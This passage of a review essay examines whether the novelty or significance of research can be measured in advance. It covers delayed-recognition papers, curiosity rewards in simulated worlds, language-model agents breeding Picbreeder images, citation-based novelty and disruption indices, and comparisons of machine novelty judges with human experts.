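They conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional, which is true of mild delays. The top 1% of papers have coefficients of about 33 or more, and a paper with no citations until it received ten in year 8 would score 35. The thousand most extreme cases, with coefficients of 318 or more, are about one paper in 22,000. Both figures are shares of all papers, most of which never become important. The share of important papers that went unnoticed at first would be more useful.

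William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 paper on preparing graphitic oxide has the second-highest coefficient. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2007. Physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, and graphitic oxide proved a convenient material for making similar sheets. A chemist in 1958 could have seen that the method was good, but could hardly have known about graphene. The hindsight thesis seems right in this case, because later events created most of the paper's importance.

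Other cases are less clear. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points introduced what statisticians now call principal component analysis. Its awakening year is 2002, but statisticians had already been using the technique for decades, presumably citing textbooks and later papers. The coefficient reflects when people started citing Pearson, long after they had started to value the idea. Eleven of the 15 most extreme papers awoke between 1997 and 2007, which is also suspicious. The growth in scientific publishing and the arrival of online archives may have contributed, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between papers of different ages can be misleading.

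Many of the delays in recognition depend as much on who reads a paper as on when. Of the thousand top "sleeping beauties" (papers recognized long after publication), about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from fields other than their own. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of friendships in a karate club went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted the club as a standard test for programs that find communities in networks. Anthropologists may have been right that the paper mattered little to anthropology. A reader who knew several fields might have recognized the value of some of these papers earlier, but nobody could have recommended Zachary's study to network scientists before their field existed.

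### How much foresight is enough

The strong form of the hindsight thesis, that no one can judge significance in advance better than chance, is very hard to believe. Polanyi recalls that in 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. If true, the result would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission, and a score based on surprise would have ranked the paper near the top. Physicists ignored it even though they could not find the mistake, and it appears that they missed nothing.

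Early neglect also helps predict later neglect. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, summarises his earlier finding that a rarely cited paper's chance of becoming widely cited falls rapidly as the period of neglect gets longer. Most papers that nobody has cited for 30 years will not become widely cited.

A weaker form of the thesis, which allows for both foresight and surprise, is more plausible. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals will turn out to be important, and that a score puts 5 of those 10 in its top 100. A proposal in the top 100 then has a 5% chance of being important, compared with about 0.6% for the rest. The score is very useful, but it leaves half of the important proposals out of the top 100, and 95 of the proposals in the top 100 turn out not to be important. Historians could therefore easily find great discoveries that nobody expected, even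 if such a score existed.

The weak thesis therefore rules out using a score to discard ideas permanently. Deleting everything outside the top 100 would lose half of the important work, so a program should keep some low-scoring ideas and return to them when the field changes. The thesis also limits what a quick test can establish. Ke and colleagues regard their results as evidence against using short-term citation counts to measure impact. The newest papers in Tong and colleagues' tests had less than two years to collect citations, but the Hummers paper needed 49 years.

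## Do the measures hold up in open-ended search?

Researchers can use a novelty measure to guide a program through a simulated game or maze and see what it finds, without waiting decades for the result. These tests can't establish that a measure tracks scientific significance, because a maze has no scientific literature, but they can show when a measure misdirects a search.

### Curiosity in video games

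In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for prediction error, not for the game's score. The more successful version of this reward still led to higher scores than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent discovered 11 levels.

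An agent that looks for surprises in the Atari game Breakout has to play well to find them. The player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on. Losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suspect that this approach succeeds largely because game designers tend to put new sights where they want the player to go. No one arranges a laboratory this way, so the success may not carry over to research.

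### The noisy television

None of these games contained a source of endless noise, so Burda and colleagues built an environment with one. They started with a nine-room maze in which the agent received a single reward for reaching the goal, the room furthest from its starting point. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. When the researchers added a reward for prediction error, the agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

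The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. In the thought experiment behind this test, the agent should keep changing channels, since even a perfect model can't predict the next one. The television drastically slowed learning, but some agents learned to reach the goal consistently if training went on long enough.

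The remote control matters in this test because one of the rewards was designed to ignore anything the agent can't affect. To compute that reward, a network learns to guess the agent's action from the views before and after it, and the reward counts only errors in predicting the features that help with this guess. A screen that flickers by itself gives no clue to the action, so the network can ignore it. If the agent changes the channel, the new picture results from its own action, so the reward still counts errors in predicting it. Research programs are closer to this second case, because they can always generate another table of random numbers.

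Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trained a network to predict both the next view and how wrong that prediction would be. Averaged over the pixels, the reward is

*r* = (actual − predicted)² − *η* × (expected squared error)

where *η* sets how heavily the expected error counts. In small grid mazes without a television, the agent explored about as well as an ordinary curious agent. With a television that the agent could control, only the new reward led to much exploration.

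### Noise tests from 2026

Bhaskara and Wang tested their Curiosity-Critic formula, which subtracts an estimate of the error that will remain after training, in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in the learnable half of the grid always show the same pattern, while cells in the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts just inside the random half and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives its prediction error in the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

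| Reward | Error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
| Random network, given the location | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that sought out prediction errors had learned practically nothing about the learnable half. Four of the standard rewards did worse than no reward, although random walking is a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls.

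One of those four, the simplest form of learning progress, did worse than a random walk in four of the five runs. This is a limited problem for Schmidhuber's position, since Bhaskara and Wang did not test compression progress. Curiosity-Critic, which also rewards reducible error, did best. It is less clear why visit counts did so badly, because a random walk isn't guided by what is learnable either.

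The two "random network" rows use the same formula, in which one network learns to copy another that never changes, much as in the novelty measure of Salehi and colleagues. The result depended almost entirely on the networks' input. The agent did slightly better than random walking when the input was the cell's location, but failed when it was the pattern on the cell. Much of the formula's protection from noise therefore came from a person choosing a noise-free input.

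*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards in more complicated worlds. Its reward, Conditional Information Gain, uses an *ensemble* of five networks that all learn to predict what happens next. Their predictions differ for things that are new but learnable. If something is pure noise, the networks all end up predicting the same average, and the differences disappear. The reward is also smaller for a step in a plan if the earlier steps would already have removed the same differences.

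Joseph and colleagues compared this reward with six others on 12 tasks, five of which contained noise that the agent could trigger. In two tasks, for example, the floor changed to new random colours whenever the agent used the "drop" action, which had no other use there. They also withheld the goal from the agents and counted how often the agents happened to reach it.

In all three grid-world tasks with noise, five of the seven rewards led to almost no successes. The exceptions were Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore, an older reward based on the same kind of disagreement. One of the five that failed multiplied Plan2Explore's reward by a bonus for avoiding repetition, so a measure that works despite noise can fail when combined with another. Yet the same combination did best on a button puzzle with noise, and Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation.

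Noise that can't be learned is therefore a nearly solved problem in small simulated worlds. Ensembles can resist it, as can formulas that estimate and subtract the unavoidable error. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried their version in anything more complex than the grid.

### Learnable trivia

A measure that resists noise can still reward learning trivia. In the learnable half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid, for example, the agent that memorises the patterns best wins, even though the patterns are meaningless and nobody needs to know them. This is reasonable in a test of noise resistance, but it does not show that the measure tracks significance.

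Like the thousand scrambled files, an old telephone directory shown on the maze's television could occupy an agent for years. The models in an ensemble would make different predictions about each page until they had learned it, and the same would happen with the next page.

Variety is also a poor guide to success. On the noise-free grid-world tasks, Joseph and colleagues measured how evenly each agent spread its visits over the available positions. The same two rewards produced the most even spread on every task, but only one of them did especially well, and only on one task. On the other two tasks, agents guided by Conditional Information Gain spread their visits less evenly but had more successes.

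### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website open from 2008 until about 2016, is the standard example of an open-ended search that produced things people valued. Visitors to the site bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by taking the position of every point and returning a colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and the site made altered copies of the networks behind them. They could publish a picture after any number of rounds, and anyone else could continue from it.

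The surviving dataset contains 9,758 published pictures with their ancestry. One of them shows a car, and its ancestors include a frog, an eye and a face. Stanley and Lehman's supporters find such lineages persuasive because someone who wanted a car would be unlikely to start with a face. In an earlier experiment, a program that evolved pictures towards a known Picbreeder image failed to reproduce it. Other training methods have since reproduced such images well, so a search with a target can find them, provided someone already has the image to use as the target.

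Visitors to Picbreeder decided what was interesting, rather than a formula. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which are language models that can also take images as input. This is one of the longest tests so far of a search guided by a foundation model.

### The replication

Each session begins with a sample of 100 pictures from the shared archive. The model chooses one to continue from or starts from scratch. In each of 20 rounds it picks favourites from 15 pictures, so it sees about 300 candidates before publishing one with a title. Separate copies of the model rate published pictures from 1 to 5, and the ratings influence which ones appear in later samples. A run lasts 2,000 sessions, and Earle and colleagues ran each version six times, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

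The researchers wanted to give the models as little guidance as possible, but the instructions still included the goal of evolving "images that resemble familiar real-world objects". This goal left the models freer than a program with a single target.

Earle and colleagues compared the archives on three main scores:

- *Visual coverage* measures how varied the pictures look. A program turns each picture into an embedding and picks 100 pictures that are far apart. The score is the distance from the most isolated remaining picture to the nearest of those 100.
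- *Semantic coverage* does the same with one-sentence captions written by a model.
- *Semantic recall* takes 1,824 names of everyday things and measures how well the best picture for each name matches it.

Higher is better on all three.

| Archive | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Semantic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Default agents | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
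| A quarter of selection steps random | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.088 |
| Full memory of the session | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
| Human visitors | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |

The default agents were no better than chance at producing visual variety, since their score differed from the random score by only 0.002, which is less than the uncertainty in the random score. They did much better at producing recognisable things, but their archives usually contained dozens of trivial variations on the same picture, such as a fox or a fishbone. Earle and colleagues find the human archive more evocative and more diverse, with sharper pictures and bigger changes from one published picture to the next.

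The researchers tried three changes that might make the agents more like people. First, they replaced some of the model's choices with random ones. A moderate amount of randomness increased variety but made the pictures less sharp. A few recognisable forms appeared even when every selection within a session was random and the model only chose starting points and rated the results. The model's preferences were therefore still guiding the search, though slowly.

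The second change was to the model's memory. With no memory of earlier rounds, the agents kept publishing duplicates. Remembering one round helped a lot, but remembering ten produced a huge number of nearly identical pictures of soda cans seen from above. With full memory, the agents also had to explain how each picture differed from the archive. Variety returned to about the default level, but many of the pictures were abstract or noisy.

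The third change gave the agents different personalities, written by another model. One agent, "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay", published a large set of almost identical plain red squares. Agents tended to keep building on their own kind of picture when there were only ten personalities. With 1,000, an agent rarely found its own kind in the sample and had to build on another agent's. Variety rose on both coverage scores.

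However, 10% to 20% of the pictures in these archives were dense, mostly grey patterns that looked like nothing in particular. Such patterns rarely appeared under the other settings. Earle and colleagues suspect that they work like adversarial images, which exploit faults in a model's vision. A model playing someone who looks for "the smell of cinnamon" may report it in almost any texture.

### What the scores missed

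The archive with the grey patterns scored 0.734 on semantic coverage and the human archive scored 0.730, which is no real difference. Of the 13 versions of the system, the one with 1,000 personalities had the highest score. Choosing a version by this score would apply very light optimisation pressure, and none of the agents saw the score, but the choice would still favour a setting that fills part of the archive with noise. That setting may be the best of the 13 overall, since it also had the highest visual coverage and nearly the highest recall.

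This result is less surprising because the coverage scores depend on only about 101 pictures that are far apart. The other 1,899 in a run could all be copies without changing the score. An archive of 2,000 contains between 200 and 400 grey patterns, more than enough to determine the score if their captions differ. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning each pattern several times to see whether the model's descriptions vary, but they have not done so yet.

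The researchers also tried averaging how well each picture matched its closest noun, which would penalise meaningless patterns. But they found that an agent could score well by publishing one good picture over and over.

Earle and colleagues knew which archive people had made, and they did not ask independent judges to compare the archives blind. That knowledge could partly explain why they find the human pictures more evocative, and the scores may be right where they disagree with the researchers. But noticing duplicate soda cans doesn't require refined taste. The researchers also designed the scores to capture what they thought was special about the human archive, which should have given the scores a good chance of succeeding. The human archive came first or joint first on two of the three scores, so the scores are informative, but not good enough to replace looking at the pictures.

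The results are mixed for the view that foundation models already know what people find interesting. The models could recognise a promising shape and develop it, but they were poor at moving on from it. In trial runs where they could publish at any time, they published minor variations in quick succession, even after a warning. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored lower on recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to mushrooms.

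### Simple systems that meet formal criteria

Earle and colleagues think most of their settings deserve longer runs, but an archive as large as the human one would cost about $10,000 with full memory. Even with unlimited money, an endless search might not be worth running.

Researchers in artificial life had proposed various requirements for open-ended evolution, such as individuals that reproduce reliably and a medium that allows practically unlimited variety. In his 2019 article "Open-Endedness for the Sake of Open-Endedness", Hintze described a simple evolving system he had built that he claimed met all of them, though he did not think it rivalled the complexity of living things. He concluded that the requirements were too weak, and that researchers should work on defining complexity and diversity instead of pursuing endlessness for its own sake.

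Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness* (2020) supports the call for precise definitions but defends open-endedness as a subject worth studying in its own right. *Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019) likewise describes turning it into an algorithm as a grand challenge. Both views are compatible with Hintze's main point, because open-endedness can be a worthwhile goal even if the current tests for it are too easy to pass.

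*Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (Sayama, 2024) studies what allows complexity to keep growing. It builds on a model that assigns fitness with a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into an arbitrary-looking number. A hash function suits this purpose because it can score an entity of any size, but the scores are unrelated to whether the entity is useful or interesting to anyone. If such a system counts as open-ended, then open-endedness in this sense is not evidence that what a system produces is valuable.

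The formal criteria can still be useful for rejecting systems, because a search that has stopped producing anything new is not open-ended. The Picbreeder agents with no memory came close to that point, with visual coverage of 0.527, well below the 0.612 for random choice.

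## Do novelty scores for published papers measure what they claim to?

Published papers are better than bred pictures for testing novelty scores, because we can compare each paper with earlier work and see whether later papers cite it. For some papers, we also have a record of what experts thought.

### Unusual combinations of journals

Most scores for papers rest on the idea that new knowledge comes from combining old knowledge in unusual ways. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues used the journals in a paper's reference list to stand for the knowledge it combines. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in reference lists, and compared this with the count after a computer had shuffled the citations at random:

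*z* = (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation

A low *z* marks an unusual pair. Lee, Walsh and Wang later replaced the shuffling with a ratio, which Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, write as

commonness = (*N*ᵢⱼ × *N*) ÷ (*N*ᵢ × *N*ⱼ)

Here *N* is the number of all pairs of references in a year, *N*ᵢ and *N*ⱼ are the numbers of pairs that include journal *i* or journal *j*, and *N*ᵢⱼ is the number that include both. Suppose there are a million pairs, of which 10,000 include a heart journal and 20,000 a diabetes journal. The expected number that include both is then 200. If only 50 do, the commonness is 50/200, or 0.25. The paper's novelty score, which Bornmann and colleagues call U, is the negative logarithm of the commonness at the tenth percentile of its pairs. If that commonness is 0.25, the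 score is 1.39.

Uzzi's team studied 17.9 million papers and found that the most cited ones drew mainly on conventional combinations of journals but included a few unusual pairs. Papers with both features were nearly twice as likely as others to be very highly cited.

An author could raise U without changing the research by adding irrelevant references. A paper with 20 references has 190 pairs. Adding two references to journals in remote fields brings the total to 231, and 41 of these, or 18%, include an added reference. If those 41 are the paper's rarest pairs, the tenth percentile falls among them, and the two added references determine the score. Few authors have had a reason to do this, but a search that selected papers by U would favour papers with such references.

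It is also doubtful that reference lists record where ideas come from. Tahamtan and Bornmann interviewed researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. The interviewees traced their ideas to practical problems and conversations with colleagues, and had cited earlier work mostly to put the ideas in context.

### First-time combinations

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Their score is

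W = Σ (1 − cosᵢⱼ), summed over the paper's new pairs

where cosᵢⱼ measures how similar the two journals' usual companions in reference lists are. If a paper makes one new pair with a cosine of 0.9 and another with a cosine of 0.1, its score is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. A pair counts only if another paper repeats it within three years. This condition removes some flukes, but it means that nobody can compute W when a paper first appears.

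Papers with a high W tended to receive fewer citations at first than other papers, but more after several years. They were more likely to become very highly cited and to stimulate other influential work, but their citation counts also varied more. Mairesse and Pezzoni found a similar delay for French physicists. Anyone who tested W against only two years of citations might therefore conclude that novelty reduces a paper's citations.

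### The disruption index

The disruption index measures whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on, or together with it:

*D* = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. Researchers often count these papers over five years.

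Suppose the glucose laboratory publishes its paper linking pulse to blood sugar. Twelve later papers cite it but none of its references, three cite both, and five cite only the references. Then *D* = (12 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.45. If heart specialists write another 80 papers that cite only the references, *D* falls to 9 ÷ 100 = 0.09, although the laboratory's paper is as good as before.

A paper can also score well on the index because its author doesn't know the literature. For example, a paper that renames the trapezoidal rule without citing a calculus textbook could score well, because the nutrition researchers who cite it are unlikely to cite the textbook either.

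### Is science becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption of papers and patents had been falling for decades. They analysed almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues attributed the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the original histograms, though not from the analysis.

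When Holst and colleagues left out the maximum scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became smaller for patents. They also checked 100 papers listed without references in SciSciNet, an open database, and found that 93 did cite earlier work. Records with missing references have become rarer over time, so the average score could fall even if science had not changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used poor data. The critics' sample included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Web of Science, the database behind the main analysis of papers, contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked, and had proper references for 45 of those 48. Some important papers, such as Dennis Gabor's on holography,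 really do cite nothing.

Average disruption still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010 when the zero-reference papers were removed from the critics' data. The critics' statistical model, applied to the original data, gave a fall of 0.082, about 90% of the gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131). That gap also suggests that the index has some connection with significance.

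The two sides published a comment and a reply in *Nature* on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their title to "Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption", as cited in the reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). This narrower claim is compatible with a real decline, and the evidence favours both. The size of the decline depends heavily on the database.

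The faulty records are a bigger problem for selecting individual papers than for measuring the trend. In SciSciNet, 8.9 million of 39.9 million papers had the maximum score, and 97% of those had no recorded references. A program that picked the most disruptive papers would mostly pick ones whose references are missing from the database. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) avoids this by scoring only papers that have both references and citations. Even then, the index describes how other scientists received a paper, so it cannot help anyone choose what to study next.

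### Two tests against experts

Experts on F1000Prime, later renamed H1 Connect, recommended biomedical papers and tagged them with reasons such as "new finding". Bornmann and colleagues compared these tags with the novelty scores of 23,206 papers from 2013 to 2015. The table shows how the expected number of tags changed when a score rose by one standard deviation.

| Tag | U (unusual pairs) | W (first-time pairs) |
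|---|---|---|
| New finding | +7.5% | −3.9% |
| Interesting hypothesis | +17.7% | +1.6% |
| Technical advance | +28.8% | −0.1% |
| Novel drug target | +58.8% | −4.1% |
| Confirmation of earlier work | −13.5% | −0.7% |

U agreed with the experts on all five tags. W contradicted them on three of the four novelty tags, and a simple count of new keywords did no better. But even U was a weak predictor for any single paper. U and the year of publication together accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in "new finding" tags and 2.8% for drug targets, as estimated by a rough measure called pseudo-*R*².

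The test may also have used miscalculated values of W. Bornmann and colleagues report a value of −152.86, although none of the terms in W's formula can be negative. They got similar results when they sorted papers into three broad levels of novelty, so a calculation error might not fully explain W's failure.

Uzzi's atypicality score fared much worse in a later test. In *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 874 *PLoS ONE* papers that experts had tagged as novel and matched each with an untagged paper from the same issue and discipline with the same number of authors. The score clearly agreed with the experts only on drug targets. It agreed weakly on hypotheses, showed no clear difference for technical advances, and tended to rate papers tagged for new findings as less novel than their matches.

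Zhao and colleagues proposed a replacement that uses the subject terms librarians assign to medical papers. They measured how far apart two terms are in meaning, in the official subject tree, and in a network linking terms that appear on the same papers. The most distant 10% of pairs count as novel, and a paper's score is the share of its pairs that are novel. A paper with four terms has six pairs, so four novel pairs give it a score of 0.67.

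This score differed in the expected direction for every tag, but only slightly. Tagged papers averaged 0.138 and their matches 0.135. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.51, barely better than chance, and about 0.56 for hypotheses. One of the distant pairs in the paper's example of high novelty is "Humans" and "Image Processing, Computer-Assisted", a familiar combination in medical imaging. The network also includes publications up to 2019, although the scored papers date from 2007 to 2015, so a new combination that later became popular would look less novel.

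### Why the atypicality score passed once and failed once

Bornmann and colleagues tested Lee's ratio, while Zhao and colleagues tested Uzzi's original *z*-scores, taken from SciSciNet. A pair of journals that appears 50 times instead of the expected 200 has a commonness of 0.25 on Lee's ratio, and so does a pair that appears 5 times instead of 20. If the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, their *z*-scores are about −10.6 and −3.4. Uzzi's score therefore depends much more than Lee's on how often authors cite the journals.

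The comparisons also differed. In the 2019 study, all the papers came from the recommendation service, and the main analysis controlled only for the year. If drug researchers cite an unusual mix of chemistry and medical journals, U could predict the "drug target" tag just by reflecting their field. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier criticism that scores from reference lists may measure interdisciplinarity instead of novelty. They matched papers by journal and discipline, which should remove much of the effect of field. This matching is also closer to the task of a research program, which has to choose among ideas in one field.

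But the 2026 test was noisier, since some papers may have gone untagged because no expert on the service had read them, rather than because experts found them unoriginal. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the matching five times and counted the same 874 tagged papers each time, which probably makes their results look more certain than they are. Together, the studies suggest that unusual references are weakly related to novelty across biomedicine, and that much of the relationship may come from differences between fields. To settle the question, someone would have to run both versions of the score on the same papers with the same controls.

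### Changing the earlier literature

Liu and Zhai found a way to test novelty scores without experts or citations. They keep the paper the same, change the collection of earlier papers that a system compares it with, and check whether the score moves in the right direction. Their benchmark has three axioms:

- *Redundancy*: the score should fall as the collection covers more of the paper's content.
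- *Relevance*: the score should rise as the collection becomes less relevant to the paper.
- *Temporality*: the score should fall as the collection moves later in time.

They tested ten systems, two of them only on redundancy, with papers from ten areas of AI research. For five systems, the table gives the percentage of papers whose score moved correctly.

| Change to the collection | Nearest-paper distance | Neighbourhood density | NovaScore | AI Scientist check | RAG-Novelty |
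|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100 | 99 | 73 | 70 | 28 |
| Add a quarter of the paper's claims, reworded | 66 | 53 | 43 | 50 | 24 |
| Switch to a distant field | 100 | 99 | 46 | 89 | 29 |
| Remove the works the paper cites | 59 | 79 | 38 | 64 | 23 |
| Use later papers instead of the newest earlier ones | 42 | 36 | 31 | 40 | 17 |

The first two systems use embeddings. One measures a paper's distance to the closest earlier paper, and the other compares the density of papers around it with the density around its neighbours. NovaScore splits a paper into claims and has a language model check each one against the collection. Random scores would be right about half the time, but ties count as failures, so a score that rarely changes can fall well below 50%.

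The AI Scientist, an automated research system from 2024, uses a language model to search the literature and decide whether an idea is novel. Liu and Zhai tested this check in three of the ten areas, using the model's probability that a paper was novel. For 30% of papers, the probability did not fall when the collection contained an exact copy. When the collection contained a quarter of a paper's claims, the check did no better than chance. It was good at detecting a switch to a distant field, so the retrieved papers do affect its output, but a research system mostly needs to recognise close predecessors.

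One could object that a paper may be novel even if others have made each of its claims separately, as with the bridge. Liu and Zhai reply that they require only that such a paper score lower than it would if nobody had made any of those claims. This seems reasonable, though the benchmark doesn't set how much lower the score must be.

Nearest-paper distance also did poorly on real disputes about novelty. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which a conference reviewer said a paper was not new and named an earlier one. Adding the earlier paper to the comparison set lowered the score in only 25% of cases, because the score changes only if the added paper becomes the closest one. The earlier paper typically ranked eighth in closeness.

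OpenNovelty, which compares individual claims with individual earlier papers, did much better. In tests on 100 papers from two areas, it found every exact copy and about 77% of the cases in which the claims were spread over several papers, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered collections. It used about half a million tokens (word fragments) per paper. Language models can therefore check novelty fairly well if they compare claims one by one. Liu and Zhai warn that a system could pass all their tests and still assess novelty poorly. Their collections also held only one or two thousand papers.

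### A correlation of 0.69

RAG-Novelty retrieves papers related to the one being scored, then gives a language model that paper's title and abstract, along with the average date and similarity of the related papers. The model rates the paper's novelty from 1 to 10. RAG-Novelty did worst of the five systems in the table, but it was by far the best at predicting human ratings.

Liu and Zhai compared the scores of eight systems with reviewers' ratings at the ICLR conference. In 2022 and 2023, the review form asked separately about "technical" and "empirical" novelty and significance. For each question, Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which the reviewers agreed. Seven systems had correlations between −0.20 and 0.18 with the ratings. The eighth, RAG-Novelty, had a correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty, with an AUROC of 0.89, and a correlation of 0.58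 for empirical novelty.

Liu and Zhai then gave RAG-Novelty each paper with the evidence retrieved for a different, randomly chosen paper. If the system had been comparing papers with earlier work, its performance should have dropped sharply. But the correlations stayed at 0.68 and 0.58, so its scores depended almost entirely on the title and abstract.

RAG-Novelty was probably responding to overall quality. The conference accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high technical-novelty ratings and rejected 99 of the 100 with low ratings, so a score that predicts acceptance will also seem to predict novelty. RAG-Novelty predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.83. When Liu and Zhai looked only at accepted papers, the correlation with novelty ratings fell to 0.15 or less and was no longer statistically significant.

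This last result is weaker than it looks because only one of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the low-rated group. With so little variation in the ratings, even a good novelty score might have failed to predict them. The swapped-evidence result is more convincing because it shows directly that the system ignored the earlier literature.

The failure is weaker evidence about whether language models can recognise promising work. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini predicted ICLR acceptance almost as well from thoroughly reworded abstracts as from the originals, and it could rarely name the conference, so it was probably not just remembering the papers. But the reviewers gave a single rating for novelty and significance combined, so their ratings are a poor test of either one alone.

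### What citations can show

A citation shows that someone found a paper worth mentioning, and many citations are reasonable evidence that it affected later work. But they don't show why researchers cited it. Researchers may cite Mary Tai, for example, only because her formula is convenient, which is evidence of use but not of novelty. A judge trained on citations learns from those made for novelty and those made for other reasons alike.

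Citations can also miss contributions that experts value. Bornmann and colleagues found that papers with higher expert recommendations were more likely to be tagged as reporting negative results. Papers with more citations seemed less likely to have this tag, though the difference was not statistically significant. A trial showing that a drug doesn't work may save many patients from taking it and still attract few citations. Earlier work that Bornmann and colleagues cite found a clear but fairly weak correlation between expert recommendations and citations overall.

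A paper's citation count also depends on when someone measures it, as the delayed success of papers with a high W shows. Experts could in principle provide a separate check, but Bornmann and colleagues suspect that citations influenced the F1000Prime experts. If so, the experts' judgments agree with citation counts partly because the experts had seen the counts.

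## Do experts agree with machine verdicts on new research ideas?

An idea that exists only as a proposal has no citations or tags, so evidence about published papers is little help in checking a machine's verdict on it. Researchers have to ask experts in the field, or carry out the idea and examine the results. They have done both, mostly with ideas about language models and other parts of computer science.

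### Questions from published papers

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested machine judges on research questions, which are easier to compare than full proposals because they don't include a method. They started from about 200,000 recent computer science papers and kept only highly cited ones published at a conference or in a journal. Language models then identified the questions each paper set out to answer. The resulting benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions from 746 papers. People checked 50 questions against the papers and approved all of them.

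Six language models read the earlier work behind each question, listed gaps in it, and wrote five questions of their own. Two machine judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. Each judge scored every question alone, and then scored the published question side by side with a model's five. A model won if the best of its five questions scored higher than the published one. GPT-5.5 did best, with these results for non-obviousness:

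| Judge | Wins, scored alone | Ties, scored alone | Wins, side by side | Ties, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 48.4% | 79.3% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 39.2% |

These win rates overstate GPT-5.5's performance, because it had five attempts to beat each published question. If all six questions were equally good and the judge never gave ties, at least one of the five would beat the published question 83% of the time. Gemini's 79.3% is therefore no evidence that Gemini prefers a typical GPT-5.5 question to a published one.

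Two experts then compared the published question with GPT-5.5's best one in 50 randomly chosen cases, without knowing which was which. They judged only non-obviousness.

| Evaluator | Generated question wins | Published question wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The experts' verdicts and the machines' scores leaned in opposite directions. Part of the difference may come from the design, since the "best" of the five questions was presumably the one the machines scored highest, and the highest of several scores tends to be an overestimate. This is unlikely to explain Expert 1's verdicts. Expert 2's preference is much weaker, and a split of 28 to 19 could easily be chance.

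The two experts gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, whereas an expert and a machine agreed in only 22% to 40%. Most of this agreement reflects how often each judge gave each verdict overall. If Expert 1 and Gemini had chosen at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed in about 19% of cases, and they actually agreed in 22%. The two experts would have agreed in 50% by chance and actually agreed in 60%. A machine's verdict on a particular question was thus almost useless for predicting an expert's, and even one expert's verdict was only a modest guide to the other's.

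### Narrow questions

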